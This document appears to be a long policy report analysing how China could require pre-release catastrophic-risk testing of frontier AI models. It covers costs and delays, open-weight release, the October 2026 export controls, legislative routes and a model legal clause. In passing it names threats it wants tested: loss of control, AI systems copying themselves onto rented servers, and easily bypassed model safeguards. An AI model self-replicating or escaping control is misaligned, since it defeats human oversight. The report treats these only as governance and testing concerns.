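China's main plan for spreading AI is AI Plus. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) sets targets for the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents but does not define the rate. CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* is an English version of a related plan for factories. China Briefing's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* gives the broader economic targets in the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030.

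| Goal | Target | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Use of smart devices and AI agents | Above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 | AI Plus |
| Core digital industries | 12.5% of GDP by 2030, up from 10.5% in 2024 | Five-year plan |
| Research and development spending | Growth of more than 7% a year | Five-year plan |
| General-purpose models in manufacturing | Three to five in "deep application" | AI + Manufacturing |
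| Companies that serve as examples to others | 1,000 | AI + Manufacturing |

Companies could meet most of these targets with models already on the market. For example, a factory using an AI agent to schedule repairs doesn't need the most capable model released that month.

China also wants to depend less on American chips. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that this is the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States, which put it two years behind. By Liang's account, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

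Open-weight models partly make up for this shortage. Developers around the world improve them for free, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them. Open models also attract users abroad. According to Cheung and Wang, downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, and developers have built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen. Li Zixuan, a director at Zhipu (Z.ai), has said the company has to be open to enter the American market because customers there won't accept a Chinese company's programming interface (API).

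The State Council backs this strategy. In AI Plus, it encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source contributions. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) suggests that wide adoption of Chinese open models could change whose technology the world relies on.

### Where testing would get in the way

A delay would matter most to a company in a close race. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, the day before Xi spoke at the Shanghai conference. Within a day, K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). An unexpected two-week hold would have pushed the release past the conference and might have kept K3 from the top spot. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that this kind of attention helps Chinese start-ups attract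 investors and staff.

Testing would also use scarce computing power. Scientific American reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it couldn't keep up with demand. Any chips it had set aside for tests could not have served paying customers. However, Asia Society describes the shortage as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". It adds that Chinese labs also lose engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips. The same engineers might have to prepare models for testing.

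Mandatory testing would be harder for start-ups than for large companies. A start-up with one model can't spread the cost of a testing team over many products, as Alibaba can.

Officials' incentives may be a bigger obstacle than any of these costs. AI Plus gives provincial governments adoption targets, and officials can point to a product launch they helped with but can rarely show that a test they insisted on prevented an accident. The State Council also asks officials to "optimize" security assessment and filing, and an official with a 70% target to meet is more likely to make the tests faster than to make them better.

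Companies would probably lobby against a strict testing rule. When officials considered limiting AI exports in 2026, industry participants reportedly warned that tighter controls could slow innovation and make Chinese companies less competitive abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

### A rough estimate of the burden

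#### Cost

DeepSeek published enough about V3, its December 2024 model, to allow a rough calculation. It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running the finished model. The computing cost of a test, as a share of training, is therefore about:

test tokens ÷ (3 × training tokens)

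The ratio of testing computation to training computation does not depend on the model's size. In the simulated network attack, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 up to 100 million tokens for each of ten attempts, or up to one billion in total. For a model trained like V3, processing one billion tokens would take about 0.002% of the computation used in training.

A full set of tests would need far more compute. Suppose it also covered biology, chemistry and loss of control, included versions of the model with its refusals removed, and used 100 times as many tokens. Even if the chips ran these long tasks ten times less efficiently than they ran training, the share would still be only about 2%.

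The people needed for testing would probably cost more than the chips. If specialists, secure test environments and a small study with human participants cost $1 million, which is a guess, that would equal 18% of the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run. The share of V3's total development cost would be lower, because DeepSeek's figure leaves out salaries, research and earlier experiments. For a model that cost $50 million to develop, the same tests would add 2%. The expense looks minor for a leading developer but could be a burden for a small one.

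#### Delay

Moonshot's recent releases give some idea of what a two-week hold would mean. The company launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights on 27 July. It introduced its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 24 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The two launches were 100 days apart, and each schedule left 11 days between the launch and the release of the weights.

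| How the rule works | Extra delay | Share of the 100-day gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week test starts at launch and must finish before the weights come out | 3 days | 3% |
| Two-week test must finish before launch | 14 days | 14% |
| Model fails before launch, needs a month of retraining, then takes the test again | 58 days | 58% |

These figures are based on the assumptions that Moonshot's pace is typical, that testers are available immediately, and that two weeks is long enough. The last two assumptions are optimistic. Testers could have a backlog, and a study of whether a model helps novices in a laboratory might take months, so a developer would have to start it on an earlier version of the model.

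A routine two-week hold would delay each model's release by two weeks, but the delays would not accumulate, because engineers could work on the next model in the meantime. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, so the hold would lengthen that lag by about 6%. This would be a real setback, but a small one compared with the effect of the chip shortage.

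The hold might add no delay for a public chatbot registering for the first time. Registration in Beijing takes two months on average, and testers could work during that period.

### How the CAC softened its generative AI rules in 2023

The best historical evidence comes from the Interim Measures, the rules behind today's registration system. The CAC published a strict draft in April 2023. Three months later it issued a much milder final version, which MIIT and the NDRC also signed.

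| Subject | April draft | July final text |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | No separate exemption | Exempt if the public has no access |
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that data is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
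| Security assessment | Every public service | Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise society |
| Users' identity | Users must give their real identity | No such clause |
| Prohibited output | Providers must retrain the model within three months to stop it happening again | Providers must act promptly and correct the model, with no three-month deadline |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No fines of its own |

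The change on training data probably mattered most to companies. Early Chinese models learned partly from foreign internet sources that contained censored material. The draft would have set Chinese companies back by months, according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*. Officials care a lot about controlling content, but they were willing to give up a content rule when it threatened to delay the whole industry.

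Regulators kept the requirement to test models before release. The final text requires a security assessment in fewer cases, but in practice almost any public chatbot still needs one. A two-week test would also take companies much less time than complying with the data rule would have.

The requirement for good training data later returned in a form companies could meet. The official content-safety standard now lets them check samples of the data against a pass mark. A duty to guarantee that a model is harmless would probably end up like the 2023 draft, because nobody could comply with it. Companies would have less reason to oppose a duty to run specified tests and withhold any model that scores above a set limit.

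A newer case partly supports this. According to AI Safety in China, the CAC softened its rules on AI companions overall between December 2025 and April 2026 but made the protection of children stricter. So lobbying doesn't weaken every clause equally, and officials seem to protect the ones they consider most important. It isn't clear that they consider catastrophic risk that important yet. Content testing had an advantage in 2023 because the Communist Party already saw uncontrolled speech as a threat to its rule.

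### Why the conflict may be smaller than it looks

A rule on catastrophic risk would need to cover only a few companies. SemiAnalysis counts nine leading developers. If each released a major model every 100 days, testers would have about 33 models to examine a year, far fewer than the 446 generative AI services that China registered in 2025. A regulator could exempt minor releases unless they were much more capable than a model it had already tested.

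These companies are also used to testing and to dealing with a regulator, because they already have to pass the content-safety test, but dangerous-capability tests need different skills.

A serious accident could damage the industry much more than a delay would. In 2011 two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. The State Council suspended approvals for new railway projects and ordered lower speeds on new lines, although high-speed rail was one of the country's proudest achievements. If a Chinese model helped someone cause a catastrophe, foreign governments might ban Chinese models, and Beijing might stop releases for much longer than two weeks. The industry as a whole therefore has a good reason to accept testing, but each company still has an incentive to skip it because its own model is unlikely to cause the accident.

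Supporters of testing can also argue that some tests would help sell models. A bank wants an agent that stays within its permissions, so it would value tests for that kind of loss of control. But it gains little from knowing that the model cannot help with a pathogen. Chinese open models became popular abroad even though researchers kept finding that their safeguards were easy to bypass, which suggests that most users care more about price and performance than about safeguards.

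The Carnegie Endowment sees good evaluations as a way for China to make advanced AI safer without heavy-handed regulation. Tests could make some restrictions unnecessary, because a regulator who knows that a model lacks a dangerous ability has less reason to limit it. Without tests, the regulator must either trust the developer or block the model.

### What a rule could leave out

Exemptions would remove much of the remaining burden, provided the drafters chose them carefully.

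Copying the Interim Measures' exemption for internal use into a testing rule would please developers, but it would leave out powerful models that companies use only internally. A better rule would exempt academic work and small experiments that fall below a computing-power threshold. Developers would test large internal models at set points during training and could keep working unless they found a serious problem.

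**Small firms.** A company that builds a tutoring app on another company's model shouldn't have to repeat the model's biology tests. China already has a lighter registration procedure for such products. Exempting every company with few staff or little revenue would be riskier, because a start-up can build a model as capable as Alibaba's. A public testing centre or a subsidy would make more sense for such start-ups than an exemption.

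A regulator could exempt most applications as low-risk but still require testing of the general-purpose model underneath them. The developer would test that model once, and thousands of businesses could then use it without further catastrophic-risk tests. This would fit AI Plus well, since the government mainly wants that policy to increase the number of AI users.

A deadline for the testers would also help. If officials had to decide within two weeks or explain why they needed longer, companies could plan around the test. The deadline would also protect companies from delays by officials who are short-staffed or afraid to sign anything.

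None of this changes the incentives of officials who must meet adoption targets. The State Council would have to make them responsible for testing too.

### Open weights are the hardest case

Good design can make testing less of a burden, but it can't reduce the harm to industry when a company is refused permission to publish a model's weights. If a closed model fails a test, its developer can limit access, add safeguards and try again, but nobody can take back weights once they are published.

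Keeping the weights private would hurt a Chinese company more than an American one. Moonshot couldn't serve all its customers even for the first three days. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own chips. If Moonshot had to keep its model closed, it would lose the users it couldn't serve.

Some Chinese experts think the danger is small for now. A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because most people lack the computing power to run the best models at a scale that could threaten China. The United States has enough, but it already has stronger models. Webster notes that running the most capable models at full capacity can take hardware worth millions of dollars.

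This argument works better for large campaigns than for single attacks. A criminal group could rent computers for a few days, or use a smaller model trained on the large model's answers. Hardware also gets cheaper, while the weights remain available.

Cheung and Wang also explain why open weights suit China's own security agencies. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can run an open model offline, test it on classified data and keep using it if its developer cuts off service. But a developer could give these customers the weights privately, so these benefits don't require a public release.

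Chinese companies already keep some models closed for commercial reasons. ByteDance has not published its Doubao models, and Alibaba held back Qwen 3 Max. China could therefore order a company to keep one dangerous model private and still have a strong AI industry, though such an order would hurt companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai that depend more on openness.

How often this happened would depend on which models the regulator restricted. Chen Bing of Nankai University has proposed a filing requirement for basic open-source technology, security assessment and export controls for frontier technology, and little or no open release for technology central to national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban publishing any model whose weights could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find vulnerabilities in computer systems. Read literally, Huang's rule would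 cover almost every good coding model, and it would have stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3.

A higher threshold would conflict much less with industrial policy. None of the models that Shanghai AI Laboratory tested in 2025 crossed its red lines, so a rule that blocked only models above those lines would not have hurt the industry at that point. The conflict will grow as models improve, because the models that win the most users abroad will often be closest to the red lines.

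Webster concludes that Beijing can stop companies from publishing weights but has not decided how to balance openness against control. Officials allowed the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which shows that they did not consider those models' risks unacceptable, although they may not have measured the risks very carefully. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents using open models will change officials' minds, because China already monitors its internet closely, and thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to do so.

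### The October 2026 export controls

The government began looking for a balance in 2026. From June, the Ministry of Commerce led private talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* (2026). The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable models inside China. RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that officials discussed limits on funding for AI start-ups and making it a national security offence to steal or leak model technology.

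On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed a much milder measure, which would add 40 technologies to China's export control list (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 are in AI and the rest are in solar power and biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment. In the meantime, companies have to register before they export any of the listed technologies.

A Ministry of Commerce spokesperson explained how the controls would treat different ways of taking AI abroad:

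| What the company wants to do | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Export AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malware | Banned |
| Install a restricted model on servers abroad | Needs a licence |
| Install it on the company's own cloud abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
| Publish AI technology as open source | Can get an automatic licence |
| Offer a model through an API, app or website | Not covered |
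| Share technology that is already public | Not covered |

Automatic licences should let companies export almost as soon as they file. This supports the conclusion in Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the controls are "not the end of open weight". *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports, citing a social media account affiliated with state television, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. That was six days after the announcement, too soon for a thorough test.

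#### Do the controls show that Beijing will limit releases for safety?

The export controls are some evidence that China will require testing. The spokesperson said that malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure and could cause harm if non-state groups obtained it, and that AI must stay under human control. These are concerns about catastrophic risk, and they accompanied a requirement that companies must already follow. The commerce ministry also treats open-source release as a form of export, so it can learn about some models before their weights leave the country. The CAC's registration system does not clearly cover such releases.

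But the ministry is also protecting valuable technology. It plans to take technologies off the list once they are outdated, which makes sense if the aim is to keep a commercial lead, but a model that can help build a weapon is still dangerous after a better model comes out. The same announcement covers methods for making solar panels, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the controls as part of China's competition with Washington.

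The controls would do little to stop a dangerous open-weight model. AI-assisted tools for finding vulnerabilities are on the restricted list, not the banned one, so a company that published a model with this ability might get an automatic licence. The registration form covers the technology and its use, the recipient, the destination and the expected price, but not the results of dangerous-capability tests. The controls also don't limit a model that stays in China, even though people there could misuse it too.

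In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, but isn't doing so. That seems right, because officials now have a point at which they could demand test results, and they chose to let companies through quickly. They had consulted the industry for months before publishing the draft, so they probably chose openness deliberately.

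Moonshot found a different way to reduce the conflict eight days later. It said it had removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping the model's general coding skills. Unlike a filter on Moonshot's own service, this change also affects the copies that people download. If the method works, a company can keep its open-weight business and still pass a test for cyber risk. Finding out whether it works would require testing the model, including copies that had been retrained with hacking data.

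Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard gets weaker as other companies' models improve. If a rival released a better hacking model, Moonshot could publish one that was just as good and still meet that aim, whereas a legal threshold would stay where the regulator set it.

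## How a requirement could become law

Chinese regulators have twice turned technical guidance on generative AI into national standards that companies have to follow in practice, once for content-safety testing and once for labels on AI-generated material. In both cases the legal duty came first, and TC260 worked out the details afterwards. TC260 has also described catastrophic risks at length, but developers have no legal duty to test for them that a standard could spell out.

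### How two earlier rules hardened

In August 2023, the Interim Measures began requiring providers to carry out a security assessment, but they contained no test questions or pass marks. TC260 supplied both in TC260-003 in February 2024. TC260 published a draft national standard that May, and the final version, GB/T 45654-2025, came out in April 2025.

Labelling rules started with deepfakes. From January 2023, the deep-synthesis rules required a visible label on synthetic material that might mislead the public, and TC260 published a guide to labelling that August. Criminals were using face-swapping and voice cloning for fraud. Zou Xuegeng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), writes in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law* (translated by Cowhig, 2026) that this shook people's trust in what they see. In September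 2024 the CAC proposed broader labelling measures and a draft mandatory standard. The final measures, which the CAC and three other agencies signed in March 2025, require hidden labels in a file's data as well as visible ones, and require platforms to check for labels.

| Step | Content-safety test | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty takes effect | August 2023 | January 2023, for deepfakes and similar material |
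| TC260 publishes guidance | February 2024 | August 2023 |
| Draft national standard | May 2024 | September 2024 |
| National standard takes effect | November 2025 | September 2025 |
| Time from duty to standard | About 26 months | About 32 months |
| Time from draft standard to effect | About 17 months | Just under 12 months |

The mandatory standard, on labelling, moved faster than the recommended one once a draft existed. So a mandatory standard is not necessarily slower, though labelling is technically much simpler than testing a model.

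Companies also had TC260-003 to work with long before the final standard. It came out about six months after the Interim Measures took effect. If a duty to test for catastrophic risks began on 1 January 2027, the same pace would mean a provisional test by mid-2027 and a national standard in force by the spring of 2029.

In a third case, which is still under way, a TC260 practice guide from January 2026 preceded the committee's draft standard for classifying AI applications, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. TC260 seems to move routinely from guidance to a draft standard, so a guide to dangerous-capability tests would be a meaningful first step.

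But the national standard omits the warning about self-replication and weapons in TC260-003, though it keeps nearly all the parts that an assessor could score. A warning about catastrophic risk would probably have a better chance of being kept if it came with a test.

### Do the same conditions hold for catastrophic risk?

| Condition | Content test | Labels | Hacking tests | Weapons tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
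| A legal duty already existed | Yes | Yes, a narrow one | No | No |
| People had seen the harm | Yes | Yes | Partly, in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face | No |
| One regulator was clearly in charge | Yes, the CAC | Yes, the CAC | No | No |
| Officials can check compliance easily | Yes, by questioning the chatbot | Yes, by looking for the label | Partly, by repeating public tests | No, they need specialists |

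Hacking comes closest to meeting the conditions. Chinese officials have publicly described a real incident, public benchmarks exist, and Z.ai and Moonshot have each changed a release because of a model's cyber skills. A regulator could write a first test from these materials fairly quickly.

Waiting until people have seen the harm would be a mistake for weapons, because the first visible harm from an AI-assisted pathogen might be an epidemic. With deepfakes, regulators could let people encounter them for a while and still write a good labelling rule.

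The missing duty matters most because it is the only condition officials can meet on their own, and they can do so quickly. The CAC published its draft rules on generative AI less than five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Five routes to a requirement

The times in the table run from the first public draft to the date the text took effect. They leave out the work before a draft appears, which can take years.

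| Route | Who decides | Recent pace | Internal and open-weight models? | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add tests to GB/T 45654 | TC260 drafts, the standards authorities issue | 17 months for the current version | Internal no, weights doubtful | No registration |
| New mandatory GB standard | State Council, or a body it authorises | 12 months for labelling | Weights possibly, internal doubtful | Depends on other laws |
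| Amended CAC measures | CAC and the ministries that co-sign | 4 months for the Interim Measures, 7 for AI companions | Both, if the text says so | Suspension, warnings, small fines |
| State Council regulation | State Council | 38 months for the network data regulation | Both | Large fines, closure |
| General AI law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | 12 to 23 months for the three main data and cybersecurity laws | Both | Any, including detention |

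Adding tests to GB/T 45654 would be the easiest change, because providers already need its assessment to register. A company might object that a standard supporting a content rule can't add weapons-related tests. Regulators could answer that the Interim Measures also protect national security and people's health. Few companies would want to argue while waiting for a registration number. The new tests would still have the same gaps as the registration system for internal models and published weights.

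A mandatory standard could close the gap for model weights if its drafters defined publishing weights as providing a product. A separate rule would have to set the penalties, as with the labelling standard.

Amending the CAC's own measures would be quick and could remove the exemption for internal use. MLex (2025) reported in December 2025 that China's internet authorities were considering a stopgap AI rulebook while the full law was on hold, so broader CAC rules may already have some support inside the government.

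The penalties would be weak, however. China's Administrative Penalty Law generally lets a ministry's rule create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. A 2021 State Council notice caps those fines at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), or 200,000 yuan where a violation harms life, health or financial security, unless the State Council approves more. Such a fine would be trivial for a company of Alibaba's size. Suspending a chatbot is a much more serious threat, but it would not stop people from using model weights they have already downloaded.

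A State Council regulation could impose any administrative penalty except detention, but it can take years to finish. The CAC published a draft of the network data regulation in November 2021, and the final text took effect in January 2025. Adding a testing duty to an existing regulation that is due for revision might be faster. The State Council plans to revise its rules on internet information services, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). Those rules would suit a testing duty for public chatbots, but not one for a company's internal models.

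A law would be the strongest option, but the hard part would be getting to a draft. The Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law all took less time to go from public draft to adoption than the network data regulation did.

The legislature could also add a testing duty to an existing law. Zhang Yanlai, who directs a law firm in Zhejiang, told Caixin Global that this approach is more practical while a comprehensive law isn't ready (*China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause*, 2025). Zou, the CUPL scholar, thinks the Cybersecurity Law's new Article 20 raises principles from ministry rules into statute. A testing rule that began at a ministry could become law the same way.

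The most promising approach for a first requirement is probably the combination China used for labels, with a joint rule to create the duty and a mandatory standard to describe the test. The joint rule would need a firmer legal basis than Article 20. The State Council could provide one with a short decision assigning the task to the CAC and MIIT, which would take much less work than a full regulation.

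### Tests tied to emergency response

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, have made the most detailed proposal for adding catastrophic-risk tests to China's existing rules. They present testing as part of emergency management, which already has laws, agencies and political support in China. In February 2025 the National Emergency Response Plan put AI security incidents on the same list as earthquakes and infectious diseases, as something the country should monitor and prevent.

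Under the proposal, every developer of advanced models would have to keep a frontier safety policy. This is a set of "if-then" commitments, in which a company decides before a model is finished what it will do if the model turns out to be dangerous. The policy has four parts:

- thresholds, each describing a level of dangerous capability
- the safeguards that the company will add at each threshold
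- a commitment to test for those capabilities
- a plan for emergencies

Suppose a company sets a threshold at the point where a model can guide a novice through a difficult step in growing a pathogen. It tests the model at set intervals during development and use. If a test shows that the model is close to the threshold, the company tightens its filters and limits who can use the programming interface. If the next test shows that the model has crossed it, the company suspends access, following a plan it wrote months earlier to avoid having to devise a response during a crisis.

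At a minimum, the policy would have to include several thresholds above the current model's abilities. This is sensible because a company that describes only the dangers its model already poses has left itself no time to prepare for them.

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases, and the proposal assigns measures to each one:

| Phase | What developers and others would do |
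|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Adopt safety policies, share information about threats, agree on standard tests, open a channel to the authorities |
| Monitoring and early warning | Test models regularly, watch for suspicious requests, look for AI systems copying themselves onto rented servers |
| Response and rescue | Fix the fault, cut off public and internal access to a critically dangerous model, report to regulators |
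| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigate without assigning blame, revise the safety policy, rehearse past incidents |

TC260's emergency-response guide uses the same four phases, so officials would find the structure familiar. Zhang and colleagues add capability tests to the first two phases, when testing can still prevent an accident.

Their legal proposal starts with registration. Under GB/T 45654, a provider has to keep certain documents, such as a plan for monitoring the service, and its model has to pass tests for 31 risks. The proposal would add the provider's safety policy to the required documents and catastrophic-risk tests to the existing tests. The CAC would register the service only if the provider had written the policy and done the new tests.

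Regulators could use existing tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest requiring developers to run Shanghai AI Laboratory's frontier risk evaluations on every new frontier model and report the results. One red line in the framework the laboratory wrote with Concordia AI is a model "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework recommends measuring this partly with two public question sets, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench. These cost little to run, but a serious rule would also need harder tests.

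The proposal does not specify how often developers should test or who should set the thresholds. Regulators could let each company set its own, as California does, or attach specific safeguards to thresholds that the state sets. The second option would be much stricter, because a company that chose its own threshold could set it well above anything its next few models were likely to reach.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their approach works best for dangers that people can anticipate and measure. They also warn that companies might underreport what they find, and that government-run systems could become rigid.

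A bigger problem is that the proposal is meant to reduce risk throughout research and development, which registration does not cover. The safety policies would therefore need a legal basis beyond the registration standard, and Zhang and colleagues suggest writing them into a future AI law.

### What the expert draft laws would require

At least four groups of Chinese legal scholars have published their own drafts of an AI law since 2023, without waiting for the government to write one. The newer drafts differ in how much they address severe risks.

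| Authors | Versions | What they propose on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body | First version in August 2023; outline of version 4.0 in spring 2026 | A dedicated regulator, licences for high-risk activities, controls on "extreme safety risks" |
| Scholars led by Zhang Linghan at CUPL | 2024 draft; article on research priorities in spring 2026 | Risk assessment and stronger governance of advanced AI |
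| Nanjing University Law School | Version 1.0, April 2026 | Short "basic law" with prohibited and high-risk tiers |
| Four institutes led by Zhejiang University's law school | Version 1.0, October 2026 | Rights for users and lighter compliance for companies |

The CASS group began with a research project on AI ethics review, according to DigiChina's translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Zhang and colleagues report that the group's model law would require providers to set up "safety risk management systems" in advance and to assess their models' risks before and during deployment. AI Safety in China reported that a 2025 update added protection for whistleblowers and extended ethics reviews. Whistleblowers would be especially useful for enforcing a testing rule, since a company's own staff are often the only people who know that it ran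 a weak test.

The planned version 4.0 comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk directly. In an outline of ten changes, the CASS scholars ask developers of foundation models to monitor and assess risks and to take technical measures against catastrophic crises that loss of control or cascading failures could cause. They extend these duties to AI agents. But the full text had not appeared as of spring 2026, according to AI Safety in China, so it was impossible to tell whether "assess" would mean passing a test or only filing a written assessment.

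The CUPL draft would impose a broader duty. Article 9, in CSET's translation, would require developers and providers to "assess and explain the safety risks of AI products and services". Because the duty covers developers, it could apply to a model before its public launch. Article 7, in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, would also require them to use the technical and management measures needed to keep AI safe. Neither article names a dangerous capability, so a company could arguably satisfy both with the existing content-safety test.

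The CUPL scholars go further in their 2026 article, writing that risks are shifting from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme" as AI becomes more capable. They call for technical safety standards for frontier AI and rules on who is accountable for extreme risks. Many of the outside experts they invited had also worked on the CASS law. AI Safety in China takes this as a possible sign that the two groups are converging. The overlap also makes the groups' agreement weaker evidence of broad support than if they had worked separately.

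The Nanjing draft is 13 pages long, while the two older drafts are about 30 pages each. Its lead author, Chen Kun, had earlier argued for a basic law alongside separate laws on risk regulation, innovation promotion and public-sector use of AI. The draft bans uses such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance. Its high-risk tier covers activities that affect life and safety, and systems whose capacity for automated decisions or large-scale dissemination could cause systemic risk. AI Safety in China explains that the draft deliberately leaves details to later rules, so a testing duty would probably have to come later, from the separate risk law or a ministry.

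The Zhejiang draft puts more emphasis on companies' complaints. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026), it responds to duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and heavy burdens on small companies. A test before release is the kind of procedure companies complain about, although one test could also replace several overlapping ones.

Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, the Tongji University scholars who proposed a risk assessment centre, also suggest sorting open-weight models into three tiers by what they can do and how widely they could spread. The top tier covers highly capable models that would pose serious threats if malicious actors obtained them. Regulators could use this tier to decide which weights need testing before publication, but they would first have to run capability tests to know which models belong in it.

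A law could also let the central government pause the development of a dangerous model. Officials would have little basis for choosing which project to stop without tests. But if they could only require tests, they might learn that an unreleased model was dangerous and be limited to asking its developer for restraint. The power to pause would need a clear trigger and a time limit, because companies would otherwise fear that officials might use it for political or commercial reasons.

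The drafts show what China's legal experts consider reasonable, but they are poor predictors of what the government will do. Geopolitechs argues that much of the academic debate has had limited influence on policy, and that the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding rules since it regulated generative AI.

### The long wait for a general AI law

The scholars had good reason to expect a law. In May 2023 the State Council put a draft AI law on its list of bills to send to the legislature, which DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* describes as a quiet announcement. The CASS draft followed three months later. The State Council listed the law again in 2024.

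In 2025 the legislature's plan referred more loosely to legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. Many observers concluded that the law had stalled. Zhang Linghan disagreed in two newspaper essays, which AI Safety in China summarised. She argued that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints, and that China was moving towards updating many laws at once to deal with AI, such as the road traffic safety law.

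Events since then partly support her. The Cybersecurity Law gained an article on AI in October 2025, and the State Council planned to send an amended Road Traffic Safety Law to the legislature in 2026. But neither change requires AI developers to test for catastrophic risks. Updating laws one by one suits risks confined to one sector, such as those from self-driving cars. It works less well for a general-purpose model, which might help with both cyberattacks and pathogens.

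The general law regained some momentum on 11 May 2026, when the State Council and the Standing Committee published their annual plans, which Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026) quotes. The State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI. The Standing Committee was more cautious. It told the relevant bodies to proceed with research and drafting, said it would schedule a review as circumstances allowed, and placed the law in its preparatory category, which has no date for a first reading.

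Legal scholars still disagree about the timing. Two articles in state media in April 2026 opposed a unified law, and one argued that "conditions are not ripe". In Southern People Weekly's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), Yao Xu of Fudan University recommends legislating in small, fast steps.

Zhi Zhenfeng of the CASS Institute of Law, whose colleagues wrote the oldest of the expert drafts, also wants specific laws first. He told Legal Daily that the right time for a comprehensive law depends on how well legislators understand the technology, its uses and the existing rules. His immediate priorities are data, intellectual property and legal responsibility. He also wants China to raise algorithm filing and safety assessment from ministry rules to a higher level of law over the next three to five years. If the legislature did this, it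 would create the kind of statutory basis a catastrophic-risk test needs, even if the first version covered only content.

In November 2026 China still had no dedicated AI law. If the Standing Committee publishes a draft in January 2027 and it moves at the pace of the three data and cybersecurity laws, the law would take effect during 2028. Ministries might then need up to another year to write the technical rules.

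### A minimal clause

A binding requirement could be quite short if a mandatory standard contained the technical details. In plain words, it might read:

1. A developer must have a general-purpose model tested if training it took more than a set amount of computing power, or if it performs as well as models above that amount.
2. The tests cover help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control. Assessors chosen by the regulator follow a mandatory national standard and use a version of the model that does not refuse requests. If the developer plans to publish the weights, they also test retrained copies.
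3. The tests take place before staff put the model to regular use, before anyone outside the company gets access to it or its weights, and every six months while it remains in use.
4. If a result reaches a limit in the standard, the developer may not publish the weights. It may use or offer the model only with safeguards that the assessors have tested and the regulator has approved.
5. If a developer skips a test, hides a result or breaks a limit, the regulator can suspend the model and fine the developer up to 5% of its annual revenue.

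The maximum fine has a precedent in China's Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 5% of a company's turnover for serious violations.

| Question | Answer in the clause | Where the provision could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a legal duty? | Yes, paragraph 1 | A law, a State Council regulation, or a joint rule with a basis in higher law |
| Does it name catastrophic risks? | Yes, paragraph 2 | The same text |
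| Does it specify how to test? | Yes, through the standard | A mandatory GB standard |
| Does a bad result have consequences? | Yes, paragraphs 4 and 5 | A law or State Council regulation for the large fine; a joint rule could suspend a service |
| Does it reach open-weight and internal models? | Yes, paragraphs 2 to 4 | Any of the texts in the first row, but not GB/T 45654 alone |

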